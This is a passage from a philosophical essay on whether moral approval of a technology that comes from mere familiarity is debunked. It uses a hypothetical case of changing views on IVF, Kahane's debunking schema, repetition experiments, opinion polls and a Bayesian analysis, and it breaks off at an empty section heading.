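# Debunking arguments and moral approval that comes from getting used to a technology

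## What a debunking argument is, and what makes a moral verdict habituated

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its justification because of what caused it, even though the belief may still be true. Philosophers have mostly applied such arguments to broad sets of beliefs. Some trace all of morality to natural selection, on the ground that moral beliefs helped our ancestors cooperate and survive whether or not they were correct. Others trace belief in gods to upbringing. The same form of argument can apply to everyday moral judgments about technology. People often reject a new technology on moral grounds and accept it some years later, and sometimes nothing seems to have happened in between except that they got used to it. Someone who learns this about her own change of mind has a reason to ask whether she should still trust it.

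Suppose a woman called Ruth reads a newspaper article in 1975 about research on in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in a womb. The first birth from IVF is still three years away, and she judges it wrong to make a child that way. Over the next twenty years she comes across IVF in the news and in television dramas, and a colleague has twins by it. In 1995 she tells an interviewer that she sees nothing wrong with it. Asked what changed her mind, she thinks about it but can't name anything. She never read a defence of IVF or followed the medical studies, and she can't recall finding an answer to any objection she had.

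### Kahane's schema

The philosopher Guy Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), set out the form that such arguments share. It has two premises and a conclusion:

- Causal premise: process X explains why a person believes that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
- Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

"Off-track" is Kahane's term for a way of forming beliefs that would yield the belief whether or not it were true. Filled in for Ruth, the argument runs:

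- Twenty years of getting used to IVF explain why Ruth believes that IVF is permissible.
- Getting used to a practice would lead people to believe it permissible whether or not it was.
- So Ruth's belief that IVF is permissible is unjustified.

The argument needs both premises. Every belief has some cause, so the causal premise alone undermines nothing, and an off-track process does not undermine a belief it did not produce. Ruth's failure to name a reason does not establish the causal premise, since people forget reasons that once moved them. It takes experiments to find out whether familiarity changes moral judgment. The schema also assumes objectivism, the view that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes.

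*Debunking arguments* (Korman 2019), a survey of these arguments across philosophy, describes two ways to defend a causal premise. A critic of belief in abstract numbers can argue that numbers, if there are any, cause nothing and so cannot cause beliefs. Alternatively, a critic can explain the belief completely without mentioning the facts it is about. Ruth's critic would take the second approach, explaining her verdict by newspapers, television and a colleague's twins, and not by the moral standing of IVF. This critic need not hold that moral facts are unable to influence anyone, so the argument, if it works, undermines Ruth's verdict on IVF but leaves her opinions about theft and cruelty as they were, unless those too came from mere familiarity.

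### The Napoleon pill

The standard illustration of a debunking argument comes from Richard Joyce's book *The Evolution of Morality*, and McBrayer (2018) quotes it at length in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*. Suppose there are two pills, one that makes people believe Napoleon won at Waterloo and another that makes them believe he lost. You believe he lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the second pill. Joyce thinks it obvious that this discovery should undermine your confidence in that belief.

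The belief in Joyce's example is true, since Napoleon did lose, but discovering that it came from a pill still undermines it. The cause of the belief had nothing to do with the battle, and whoever handed out the pills could as easily have produced the opposite belief with the other one.

Ruth is somewhat like the pill-taker, since she might well have kept her opinion of 1975 had she lived in a country where no clinic ever opened. But a pill works at once and carries no information, whereas twenty years among people who use a technology might teach a person something about it. The subject matter also differs. Everyone knows roughly how people find out who won a battle, so everyone can see that the pill bypasses that process, but there is no such agreement on how people find out what is right. Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, holds that it is reasonable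 to make assumptions about moral truth that allow for at least a partial account of moral knowledge. The debunker then has to show that these assumptions are unreasonable without making the debunking argument itself superfluous. In Ruth's case, one such assumption might be that the permissibility of IVF depends partly on how the children fare. Anyone who accepts this will want to know what Ruth saw of the children before comparing her to the pill-taker.

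### The genetic fallacy

A familiar objection is that all debunking arguments commit the genetic fallacy, because where a belief comes from has no bearing on whether it is true or reasonable. Smyth (2021), in *A moral critique of psychological debunking*, finds the first use of the phrase "genetic fallacy" in a 1934 textbook, Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel's *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. Cohen and Nagel were fed up with popular psychoanalysis and complained that one could "refute" any argument by inventing an unflattering story about how its proponent came to accept it.

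Kahane's example is the suggestion that a painful skin disease shaped Karl Marx's view of capitalism. Even if it did, that would not show that capitalism is in good order. It would also be a poor reason to stop reading Marx, who published long arguments that a reader can check without knowing about his illness. McBrayer uses the chemist August Kekulé, who dreamt of a snake devouring its own tail, came to believe that the benzene molecule is a ring, and later confirmed it by experiment. The dream gives no reason to doubt the experiments.

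These cases show only that an origin is sometimes irrelevant, and McBrayer concludes that there is no genetic fallacy. His counterexample is a marble you have drawn from an urn but not yet looked at. If you learn that 90% of the marbles in the urn are white, you have learned something about the colour of yours from its source alone. Similarly, if a source of beliefs is right nine times in ten, you have some reason to accept a belief that comes from it. Smyth also replies to Cohen and Nagel, arguing that they mistook the aim of debunking. A debunker attacks a person's justification for a belief and draws no conclusion about whether the belief is true, so there is no bad inference to truth or falsity.

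Smyth's reply is enough for Ruth's case, since nobody using Kahane's schema would infer that IVF is wrong. But Marx had arguments that did not depend on his skin disease, and Kekulé could point to experiments that did not depend on his dream. Ruth has only the fact that IVF no longer seems wrong to her, which the debunker attributes to familiarity.

The objection to her belief has to show more than that she holds it by an accident of biography. Someone raised among flat-earthers would probably think the earth is flat, but that is no reason for anyone who has seen the evidence to doubt that it is round. The way a belief was formed can even support it. Smyth imagines a bystander who recommends a colleague's advice by saying that it comes from real care and long experience of the company. This is also a causal explanation, and it makes the advice more credible.

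### Losing support without being shown wrong

In epistemology, a defeater is information that makes it irrational to go on holding a belief as before. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, while an undermining (or "undercutting") defeater removes the support for the belief without being evidence that it is false. Korman and Locke (2021) give an example of the second kind in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*. Nysha believes there are monarch butterflies in Namibia because she read it in a book. She then learns that the author never went to Namibia, never read about it or spoke to anyone who had been there, and made everything up. She should drop the belief, but she should not conclude that Namibia has no monarchs, because an invented book is no evidence of that either.

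McBrayer illustrates both kinds with a car's fuel gauge. You believe the tank is full because the gauge reads "full". If a friend finds that the wire between tank and gauge is cut, so the needle drifts freely, you should withhold judgment. If he finds that the factory fitted the float the wrong way round, so the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, you lose your reason for thinking the tank is full and gain a reason for thinking it is empty. McBrayer objects that Kahane and others assume a belief's origin can only undermine it, when in principle the origin may also rebut or confirm the belief.

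In principle he is right. But to use the reversed gauge against Ruth, a critic would need grounds for thinking that people mostly get used to things that are wrong. Kahane's epistemic premise is weaker and corresponds to the cut wire. If the argument succeeds, Ruth should suspend judgment about IVF. It gives her no reason to return to her 1975 opinion, whose origin she should also examine.

Read literally, the conclusion of the schema might mean that Ruth's belief was never justified. Korman points out that a debunker need not say this. Ruth's approval may have been reasonable until she learned where it came from, as Nysha's belief was until she found out about the author. In that case, the argument may apply only to people who have heard it.

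McBrayer also argues that a belief's history can undermine it only if the history includes the person's evidence, because undermining means taking evidence away. He holds that learning about a cause separate from the evidence changes nothing if that cause is right no more often than wrong. This fits badly with his treatment of the Napoleon pill. He accepts that an ordinary person with no other information about Waterloo should become a sceptic after discovering the pill's role, although a pill is not evidence and has no particular tendency towards falsehood. Perhaps the pill-taker also seems to remember learning the result, and is no longer entitled to rely on that impression. Ruth's case meets McBrayer's condition more easily, because her evidence is that IVF seems all right, and familiarity is supposed to have caused that impression.

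The definition of "off-track" raises a further difficulty because it depends on what a person would believe whether or not the belief were true. Some truths could not have been otherwise, and basic moral truths may be among them. Korman and Locke imagine Fred, who believes Fermat's Last Theorem because a member of a "Fermat Society" told him that someone had proved it. The society's members know no mathematics, spread the claim for profit, and always convince the people they target. Since the theorem is a necessary truth and Fred was bound to end up believing it, he could not easily have been mistaken. He should still give up the belief once he learns all this. Korman and Locke think the belief is defeated because it lacks a suitable explanatory connection to the fact. They don't require the fact to cause the belief, which would rule out believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, and they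 admit that the right connection is hard to define. Ruth can therefore ask whether whatever makes IVF permissible, if it is permissible, had any part in leading her to approve of it. That question is easier to answer than what she would have thought in a world where IVF had a different moral status.

### Reasons that arrive later

Kahane distinguishes the claim that a belief is unjustified from the claim that nobody could justify it. The schema supports only the first. Suppose that in 1996 Ruth, troubled by her interview, reads the studies on the health of IVF children, works through the arguments about embryos, and decides that the objections fail. She holds the same opinion as before, but it now rests on those reasons rather than on how she first came to hold it. McBrayer makes the same point about the pill. A historian of the Napoleonic wars who discovers that a pill first gave him his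 belief about Waterloo need not worry, and an ordinary person can regain the justification in seconds by looking the battle up on a phone. On Korman and Locke's account, a defeater always bears on a belief given its current grounds, so a person with other good grounds may keep the belief.

Rationalization looks much the same from outside. Ruth again reads the studies and can recite the arguments, but her approval doesn't depend on them. She looked for reasons because she already approved, and if someone refuted them all, she would still approve and look for others. Kahane's distinction depends on what sustains the belief now. Whether the belief or the reasons came first doesn't separate the two cases, since Kekulé's experiments also came after his conviction. Ruth may be unable to tell which case is hers, and it could be a mix of both.

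Repairing a moral belief in this way faces a deeper obstacle, which McBrayer half concedes when he remarks that the phone is less helpful with philosophy. Suppose Ruth now defends IVF by saying that it harms nobody. A critic asks why harm should settle the matter, and why it should count for nothing that the procedure takes conception out of the body. She may answer several such questions, but at some point she will say that it just seems so to her. Kahane thinks that a belief's origins matter most at this point, where reasons have run out and only an intuition is left. Marx's critics could examine his arguments instead of his skin, but a bare intuition leaves only its origin to examine, and perhaps how well it agrees with other intuitions. Twenty years of IVF may also have weakened Ruth's sense that the natural way of conceiving matters. If so, her new argument rests partly on the same process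 as her old verdict.

For the same reason, the argument applies to fewer people than it may appear to. McBrayer warns debunkers to attack the evidence that believers rely on. He complains that one argument against religion discredits the popularity of belief in gods, which hardly any believer offers as a reason. A doctor who approves of IVF because of outcomes she has studied can ignore an attack on the feeling that it is unobjectionable, but Ruth can't, because her approval rests on that feeling.

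### Habituated verdicts

Ruth's opinion of 1995 is a habituated verdict, which is a moral judgment that a person holds at least partly because of repeated exposure to, or use of, the thing judged. The definition concerns only the causes of the judgment, so a habituated verdict may still be correct and justified, and the person may also have reasons for it. The doctor's approval may be habituated too, if years on the ward helped to form it.

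The definition also covers two different histories. The first is bare exposure, in which Ruth keeps coming across the term "IVF" but learns nothing about how the procedure affects anyone. The second is experience with feedback, in which good or bad results can correct her judgment. In this case she watches her colleague's twins grow up, and would have reconsidered if they had been ill or unhappy. We can't tell from the interview which history Ruth had, and much of the dispute over the epistemic premise depends on which it was.

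Philosophers disagree about how much a discovery like Ruth's should count. Coliva (2025), in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge*, reports that a fast-growing literature has not converged on the significance of being told "you just believe that because you were brought up to believe it". For habituated verdicts, this leaves three questions. The first is whether the debunking argument succeeds, which depends on its two premises and on what moral truth is. The second is psychological and concerns retraction, that is, whether people who learn that familiarity produced their verdict give it up or hold it less confidently. The third concerns idealized extrapolation, the attempt to work out what people would value if they were better informed and had reflected more. Anyone attempting this for Ruth would have to decide whether her 1995 approval should count in full or be discounted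 because of how she came by it.

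## The causal premise: does familiarity produce the approval?

To use Kahane's schema against Ruth, a critic has to show that getting used to IVF explains why she approves of it. "Getting used to" something can refer to several psychological processes, and the critic needs to say which one led to her approval. Psychologists have tested some of these processes in experiments on moral judgment. But the experiments last minutes or weeks and mostly concern corporate misconduct, so the critic needs further argument to apply their results to Ruth, who changed her mind about a medical technology over twenty years.

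### What "getting used to it" can mean

The most obvious way familiarity could produce approval is by weakening an emotion. When a person meets the same unpleasant thing repeatedly, the reaction to it usually weakens, which psychologists call affective desensitization. If anger or disgust makes an act seem wrong, the act should seem less wrong as the feeling fades. Perhaps the words "test-tube baby" shocked Ruth in 1975 but no longer did in 1995. Her approval would then be little more than the absence of her old disapproval. Most of the change should happen in the first few encounters, because desensitization levels off. It should also reduce disapproval of harmful practices as much as of harmless ones.

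Exposure can also create liking. In experiments that the psychologist Robert Zajonc published in 1968, people rated nonsense words and unfamiliar characters more favourably the more often they had seen them. This "mere exposure effect" can occur without an initial bad feeling. It predicts that someone who felt nothing about IVF in 1975 would come to like it through repeated exposure, whereas desensitization predicts no change in her feelings.

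Someone who keeps hearing about a practice may also conclude that many people engage in it, and therefore that it can't be very wrong. Either step can be mistaken, since a familiar story may describe something rare, and many common practices have been wrong. But this inference doesn't need repetition, so a single sentence telling Ruth that a million families had used IVF should move her as much as years of news coverage. Constant coverage of one notorious case should not move her if she knows that nobody else has done it.

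Or Ruth may have learned something about the effects of IVF. The other processes can happen through exposure alone, but learning requires experience with feedback. If learning explains the approval, then approval should fall when the results turn out badly, however familiar the technology has become. The causal premise concerns only what produced the approval, and learning is a different cause. Whether such learning brings people closer to the moral truth matters for the epistemic premise.

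These processes can easily occur together. A single visit to the colleague could dull Ruth's unease, make IVF seem ordinary and show her two healthy children. Experiments can help separate these effects by varying one and holding the others constant.

### The moral repetition effect

People judge a wrongdoing slightly less harshly if they have read about it before. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, found this in seven experiments, six of them preregistered, with 3,301 participants and 73,265 observations. The acts included sharing fake news, business misconduct and various everyday wrongs, and participants rated them as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already seen a description of them.

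*Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) reports a shift of only 3 points on a 100-point scale in two of these experiments, or a dz of 0.25. The statistic dz is the average difference between a person's ratings of repeated and new items, divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. If the differences followed a bell curve, a dz of 0.25 would mean that about 60% of participants judged the repeated items less harshly and about 40% more harshly.

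The effect seems to work largely through emotion. Repeated descriptions provoked less negative feeling, and less negative feeling was associated with milder judgments. That correlation alone would prove little, since people may feel less angry about an act because they already consider it less serious. But when Effron told participants to base their judgments on reason and not on emotion, the effect disappeared. This is better evidence because he changed how people judged instead of only measuring a correlation. He found only mixed support for the alternative explanation that perceptions of social norms were responsible.

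The instruction to ignore feelings might help Ruth less than it helped Effron's participants. They were judging acts that most people can easily give a reason against, so they still had reasons to rely on when they set their feelings aside. Ruth has never worked out what is right or wrong about IVF, so she might have nothing left to judge by if an interviewer told her to ignore how it feels.

### Headlines by text message

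In the laboratory, participants read the same descriptions several times within minutes and rate them shortly afterwards. In ordinary life, days or months pass between one mention of IVF and the next, and an emotional reaction might recover in the meantime. Pillai and colleagues therefore ran an experiment outside the laboratory, texting headlines to adults in the United States over 15 days. Participants received five headlines a day, one every two hours, and earned a few cents for replying with a rating of how interesting each one was. 607 people completed the study.

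Eight of the headlines were false reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Each participant saw two of them twice, two four times, two eight times and two sixteen times. These counts include a survey on day 16, in which participants rated the eight wrongdoings together with eight new ones. The researchers rotated the headlines between participants, so the same headline was new to some and very familiar to others.

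On average, participants rated the repeated wrongdoings 79.40 out of 100 for unethicality and the new ones 80.85. The dz was 0.12, about half the size of the laboratory effect. On the same bell-curve assumption, about 55% of people would judge the repeated items less harshly. Participants guessing the study's purpose can't explain much of this, since only 3 of the 607 mentioned a link between exposure and moral judgment when the researchers asked them what the study was about.

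More repetition lowered the ratings further, but by less each time. The curve that Pillai and colleagues fitted falls by 0.80 points per unit of the natural logarithm of the number of views, so each doubling of the views lowers the rating by about 0.55 points, and going from one view to sixteen lowers it by about 2.2. In an earlier experiment by Effron, judgments softened between the first and second reading but not detectably between the second and the sixth. A curve of this shape could explain that, because the later changes would be very small.

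Pillai and colleagues also estimated how repetition worked. Reduced anger accounted for a drop of 0.97 points, and the impression that the wrongdoing was less unusual accounted for another 0.25. So fading emotion and an inference from "common" to "acceptable" may both have played a part, with emotion playing the larger one. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of analysis can't establish causation. Their anger scale also can't measure liking, so the experiment provides little evidence about the mere exposure effect.

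Repetition changed factual beliefs too. On a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", the repeated headlines averaged 51.12 and the new ones 47.33, although all of them were false. This makes it harder to separate exposure from learning. Ruth may believe that IVF children are healthy because she saw some of them or read about studies, or because she has heard it said so often. In the second case she would still report having learned about the effects of IVF, and she might be right about them, but her belief would come partly from repetition.

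### Hearing that others condemn it

People who hear about a wrongdoing usually also hear how others reacted. Brady and Effron (2025) argue in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation* that this can offset the softening effect of repetition. A person who hears about the same act from several sources feels less strongly about it each time, but may also infer that the act has become infamous, which makes it seem worse. In their five preregistered experiments, 3,939 participants rated corporate transgressions that they had or had not already heard about from several news outlets or individuals.

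Repetition reduced condemnation in three of the five studies. The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* has the figures for two of these. In one, 1,003 British participants saw each repeated story under headlines from different news outlets, and their condemnation averaged 68.65 points for repeated transgressions and 70.52 for new ones. In the other, 807 participants saw the same headline in posts by different social media users, and the averages were 72.58 for repeated transgressions and 75.67 for new ones. The effect did not shrink when participants imagined that their ratings would become public, although Brady and Effron had expected it to.

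In the most informative experiment on this question, Brady and Effron told participants that each repeated transgression had attracted over a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' feelings, but it no longer made them condemn the acts less harshly. Getting used to something emotionally is therefore not enough to make people more accepting of it if they learn at the same time that many others object.

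People often raise this kind of objection when a technology is new. Someone who kept reading that clergy and doctors condemned IVF would get used to the idea while also learning that people she respected thought it wrong. On Brady and Effron's model, her weaker emotional reaction would affect her moral judgment only when the condemnation died down or she stopped noticing it. Ruth fits this pattern fairly well, because much of her later contact with IVF came through television dramas and a colleague, which may not have exposed her to any disapproval.

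Effron is an author of all three papers, so the experiments provide less independent confirmation than a reader might assume from their number. There is also reason to expect weaker effects outside the laboratory. *True and Moral by Repetition*, which extends the hypothesis to positive stereotypes about real social groups, points out that people have usually met such stereotypes already and may know members of the group. Further repetition adds to a judgment that is already based on other things. The same would be true of someone who knows a family with IVF children.

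### Describing a practice as old

A person can also become more accepting without any repetition. Crandall and colleagues (2009), in *Status Quo Framing Increases Support for Torture*, found that people supported torture more when they read that it was a long-standing practice than when they read that it was new. The study resembles Ruth's case more than the repetition experiments do in one respect, because supporting a practice is closer to judging it permissible than rating its severity is.

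But participants in this study did not get used to torture. They read one description, so their judgments must have been influenced by something they inferred from it or by a general preference for existing arrangements. They might have assumed that such a long-standing practice must work, or that someone in authority had looked into it. Ruth could have reasoned similarly in 1995, when clinics had offered IVF for well over a decade.

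Strictly, approval based on a practice being established is a habituated verdict only if the person learned that it was established through repeated exposure or use. A critic can still try to debunk approval that arose another way, but would be attacking a different process. The age of a practice might be evidence of something, while the fact that it no longer provokes a reaction might not be. Saying only that Ruth "got used to" IVF doesn't specify which process led to her approval.

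### From less wrong to permissible

Participants in the repetition experiments continued to judge the wrongdoings wrong. In the text-message experiment, repeated wrongdoings scored 79 out of 100 for wrongness. Pillai and colleagues write that "repetition is unlikely to make wrongdoings seem right", although it may make them seem a little less wrong. Ruth, by contrast, went from calling IVF wrong to seeing nothing wrong with it.

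The curve from the text-message experiment does not support the idea that many small shifts would add up to a large one over twenty years of exposure. If each doubling of the number of views lowers a rating by 0.55 points, lowering it by 30 points would take about 20 quadrillion views. Nobody should extend the curve that far, but the calculation shows that accumulation is an extra assumption and that the existing measurements are evidence against it.

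The effect could be larger for technologies. The wrongdoings in the experiments were severe, and one headline described someone slapping a baby for crying. Almost everyone has a firm opinion about that, whereas someone hearing of IVF for the first time may feel only a vague discomfort, which might disappear more completely. People also use technologies and live among others who use them, which is more intense contact than reading a headline. These conjectures are reasonable, but the repetition experiments provide no figures for them.

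A small shift can also change the verdict of someone who was undecided. Suppose people's opinions of a technology are spread evenly along a 100-point scale of wrongness, and everyone above some point calls it impermissible. If familiarity lowers everyone's rating by 3 points, about 3% of people will stop calling it impermissible. More will do so if opinions are bunched just above that point. So familiarity could reverse some people's verdicts while hardly affecting the average rating, and Ruth might have been one of the people near the threshold.

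### Kahane's standard

Kahane sets a strict standard for the causal premise. The off-track process must explain the belief in a way that leaves no room for a contribution from a process that tracks the truth. The pill in Joyce's example meets this standard because nothing else caused the person's belief about Waterloo.

In Ruth's case, the standard is met only if nothing she learned about IVF in twenty years helped change her mind. She may have taken in facts about IVF without noticing their effect on her, so her critic would have to rule out influences that neither of them can now observe.

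The critic might reply that the standard is too strict. Suppose that Ruth calls a practice wrong if it scores above 50 on her scale, and that IVF scored 60 in 1975. Seeing healthy children born through IVF takes off 8 points, and familiarity takes off another 3 by dulling her feelings, which leaves IVF at 49. Familiarity supplied only 3 of the 11 points, but without it IVF would be at 52 and she would still call it wrong, so her change of verdict depended on familiarity. The change also depended on seeing the healthy children, because without that IVF would be at 57.

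In this example the causal premise fails by Kahane's standard, yet the children alone would not justify Ruth in keeping her verdict. A debunker could still argue that familiarity was a necessary part of the cause, which would give Ruth a reason to be less confident. This weaker premise supports a weaker conclusion, and Ruth could keep part of her approval after the discovery. How much confidence she should lose would depend on how much of the change familiarity had produced and whether her starting point of 60 deserved any trust.

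### Opinion on IVF before and after July 1978

The polls on IVF show how hard it is to divide a real change of opinion among its causes. Histories of IVF often cite a 1969 Harris poll as evidence that most Americans then thought the technique went against God's will. Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England on 25 July 1978. In a Gallup poll that August, 60% of Americans favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. In 2024 Gallup found that 82% considered IVF morally acceptable and 10% morally wrong.

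These polls asked different questions, so subtracting one figure from another doesn't measure a change in moral opinion. A person might think IVF defies God's will and still favour letting couples use it. Many other things could also have influenced opinion in the nine years between the Harris poll and the birth. The date of the 1978 poll is still informative, because a majority already favoured IVF when there was only one IVF child in the world and hardly anyone could have used the procedure or met a family that had.

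Familiarity through use therefore can't explain that majority. Exposure through the heavy newspaper and television coverage of the birth might have contributed, since desensitization should have most of its effect in the first few encounters. But in the experiments, a handful of encounters lowered ratings by two or three points. If the public had been strongly against IVF before the coverage began, something else must have caused most of the change in opinion.

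One obvious possible cause of the rise in approval of IVF is the birth of a healthy baby in July 1978. Before then, a critic could warn that fertilization outside the body might produce damaged children, and nobody could point to a healthy one in reply. A single birth is weak evidence that IVF is safe, but it refutes the claim that IVF can't produce a healthy child. As more children were born, people had more evidence about its safety. If IVF had received the same coverage and spread as widely, but many of the children had been seriously ill, few people would expect approval to have risen in the same way. Anyone who agrees with this accepts that the children's health was part of the cause.

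Ruth could also see the benefits. In 1975 she read about a research programme, and twenty years later she knew a woman who had two children because of it. Meeting her could have made Ruth appreciate how much some people who can't have a child want one. That reason had been available all along but had not seemed important. It would not be new information in the way that the children's health was, but it might still explain Ruth's change better than dulled feelings do, and she might find it just as hard to name.

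Part of the long-term trend may have occurred without anyone changing their mind, as older opponents died and younger people grew up approving. An American who was at least 18 in August 1978 was at least 63 when Gallup polled in 2024, so most adults in the later poll were too young for the earlier one or not yet born. Younger people's approval might also come from habituation, since they have known IVF from childhood, but they had not rejected it earlier. Telling their history apart from Ruth's would require surveys that follow the same people over many years.

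### How technology changes moral beliefs without familiarity

The rival explanations are not peculiar to IVF. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list six ways in which technology changes what people believe about right and wrong:

- It adds options, and sometimes takes them away. Once mechanical ventilation could keep a body going after the brain had stopped working, doctors had to decide whether to use it to preserve organs for donation. Most ethicists came to accept this, and a new definition of death, brain death, came into use.
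- It changes the costs of a decision. Effective contraception made sex outside marriage much less risky.
- It enables new relationships, for instance with people far away whom one would otherwise never have met.
- It changes what people in a relationship expect of each other. Email on a phone has led many employers to expect prompt replies.
- It changes the balance of power. Once car buyers could compare prices online, salespeople had to bargain more honestly.
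- It changes perception. Ultrasound images led some parents to see a foetus as a patient, or as a child.

Familiarity is not on this list. Each item describes a change in people's circumstances, or in what they can see of them, that could alter the moral judgment of someone new to the technology. Danaher and Sætra do not claim that the list is complete or that any mechanism matters more than the others. They discuss only changes in moral belief and leave open whether the moral truth ever changes.

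Contraception is their clearest example of changing costs. By the estimates they cite, it cut the yearly risk of an unwanted pregnancy from more than 85% to less than 5%. This risk was one of several reasons sex before marriage had been taboo. When the risk fell, disapproval fell as well, and most people in many countries now accept premarital sex. Anyone who had disapproved because of the risk had good reason to reconsider as soon as it fell, before growing used to anything. But an observer who looked only at what people thought and when might attribute the change to familiarity.

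Familiarity may have its effect at a later stage. Danaher and Sætra describe an argument by the economist Marina Adshade that contraception also reduced the stigma of having a child outside marriage. More unmarried people had sex, some of them without contraception or with contraception that failed, and more children were born to unmarried parents. As this became more common, it also became more acceptable. The lower risk of pregnancy can't directly explain this change, because the pregnancies had happened. Better explanations are that people inferred the practice was acceptable because it was common, or that they reacted less strongly to it once they saw it every day. One technology may thus have changed one moral belief by lowering the risk of pregnancy and a related belief by making a practice ordinary.

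Familiar practices can also lose approval. Danaher and Sætra mention repeated long-haul flights for foreign holidays, which people once considered harmless and may come to consider wrong as they learn what the emissions do to the climate. Flying became more familiar during that time. Such reversals would be hard to explain if familiarity were the main influence on moral opinion about technology, but we would expect them if people changed their opinions as they learned about a technology's effects.

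Several of the six mechanisms apply to IVF. It gave infertile couples a new option, which raised questions about embryos that few people had needed to answer before. It made new relationships possible, such as the one between a child and the egg donor. Photographs of babies changed how people pictured the procedure, which they had previously imagined from phrases like "test-tube baby". The taxonomy can't measure how much each of these contributed to the rise in approval, but it puts the burden of proof on a debunker who attributes the whole rise to familiarity.

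### How much familiarity can explain

The evidence suggests that familiarity accounts for a small share of the change in public approval of IVF, though the exact share is unknown. The repetition experiments show that mere exposure can soften moral judgment, plausibly by dulling emotion. But the measured shifts are between one and three points out of 100, and they shrink with each further exposure. A majority already supported IVF in August 1978, too early for much habituation, and much of the later increase could have come from new generations, good results and visible benefits. By Kahane's standard, the causal premise is not established for public approval of IVF.

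The premise is more plausible for particular people, and how plausible depends on what they objected to. If Ruth thought in 1975 that IVF would harm the children, then healthy twins are evidence against her objection, and learning explains her change of mind well. If she thought that doctors should not discard embryos, or that conception belongs inside the body, the twins' health is irrelevant to her objection. When an objection of that kind disappears without any argument against it, a fading reaction or a growing sense that IVF is what normal people do becomes a much more likely cause.

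The 2024 Gallup poll fits this distinction. Although 82% of Americans found IVF morally acceptable, only 49% said the same of destroying leftover frozen embryos, and 43% thought that wrong. Decades of healthy births could reassure people who had worried that IVF would harm the children, but they did not help answer whether destroying embryos is wrong. Familiarity had not settled that question either, though most people have heard far less about discarded embryos than about IVF babies and so have had less chance to get used to the practice of discarding them.

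## The epistemic premise: is familiarity unconnected to moral truth?

If a critic can show that Ruth would not have approved of IVF without getting used to it, the critic still needs the epistemic premise in Kahane's schema, which is that getting used to a practice leads people to approve of it whether or not it is permissible. This premise may be true of some ways of getting used to a technology but not others.

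### Bare exposure and experience with feedback

The premise is plausible if Ruth merely kept coming across the term "IVF". Participants in the repetition experiments became slightly more lenient about acts such as harming animals to make cosmetics, although the repeated headlines contained nothing that could excuse anyone. Exposure alone therefore softens people's judgments of things that really are wrong. If IVF had been wrong and the newspapers had mentioned it just as often, Ruth's unease would presumably still have faded.

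If her experience included feedback, whether the premise holds depends on what would have made IVF wrong. If IVF had left many of the children seriously ill, she would probably have heard about it and not approved. So her approval depended on the children's health, which bears on whether IVF is permissible.

Ruth's feedback may still have been poor. Suppose IVF made one child in ten seriously ill, independently of the others. Both of her colleague's twins would still have been healthy 81% of the time, so she learned little about the risk from meeting them. She was also more likely to hear about IVF at work from a colleague who had children by it than from one whose treatment had failed. News coverage gives better feedback because it draws on many families, and reporters would probably have noticed a cluster of sick children. But the oldest person conceived by IVF turned 17 in 1995, so nobody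 could yet know how such people would fare in middle age.

### How much an approval counts as evidence

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference between the two histories precise. Suppose you think a practice is as likely to be permissible as not, so you start at 0.5. You then learn that someone with long exposure to it approves. If exposed people approve at a rate of 0.8 whether a practice is permissible or wrong, the probability that this one is permissible becomes:

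(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5

The approval has taught you nothing. But suppose feedback makes exposed people less likely to approve of wrong practices, so that they approve of permissible ones at a rate of 0.8 and wrong ones at a rate of 0.4. Then the result is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. If exposed people approved of everything 99% of the time, their approval would still leave your credence at 0.5. Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, turn this idea into a general test, in which a person's justification for a belief is undercut when she learns that the justification is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if it is false. In one of their examples, Carlos thinks Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class, and then discovers that Alice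 gives everyone an A. Ruth's justification is that IVF seems all right to her. If bare exposure makes every practice seem all right, that impression supports her belief no more than Bob's A supports Carlos's.

The rates describe how people respond to many different practices, so the calculation does not require imagining a world in which IVF had a different moral status. We can be uncertain about a moral truth even if it could not have been otherwise, just as we can be uncertain about an unproved theorem.

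The starting point of 0.5 is an assumption too. Someone who thinks that most medical treatments patients want are permissible might start at 0.9, and approval that came from bare exposure would not change that number. So even a successful debunking argument need not make Ruth suspend judgment. It removes whatever support familiarity seemed to provide, but the rest of her evidence may be enough to support a judgment.

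Most real histories are probably mixtures. If half of those exposed had only bare exposure and the other half had the feedback just described, they would approve of wrong practices at an average rate of 0.6. Learning that one of them approves, without knowing which kind of history she had, would raise the probability from 0.5 to only 0.57. More approvals don't always add support. A million approvals based on bare exposure would leave the probability at 0.5. Two approvals based on independent feedback would raise it to 0.8, but two people who read the same newspaper article share only one piece of feedback.

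Familiarity could be a fairly good guide to what is permissible even if people's reactions do not depend on whether a technology is right or wrong, because people do not get used to a random selection of technologies. Suppose that 50 of 100 new technologies are permissible and 50 are wrong, and that half of the wrong ones do so much visible damage that governments ban them before anyone gets used to them. That leaves 50 permissible technologies and 25 wrong ones. If people then approve of 80% of each kind, two thirds of the technologies they approve of will be permissible.

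Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, give an example with the same structure. A parent punishes a child whenever the child makes her angry. If lying, cheating and stealing make her angry, the child is learning something about morality, even though punishment based on anger sounds unconnected to moral truth. Likewise, a critic who examines only Ruth's psychology may overlook the doctors and regulators who would have stopped IVF if it had gone badly. In the example of the 100 technologies, however, the evidence comes entirely from the technology's survival. Anyone who knows that it is still in use can already put the probability at two thirds, and Ruth's approval adds no further evidence.

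### Greene on unfamiliar problems

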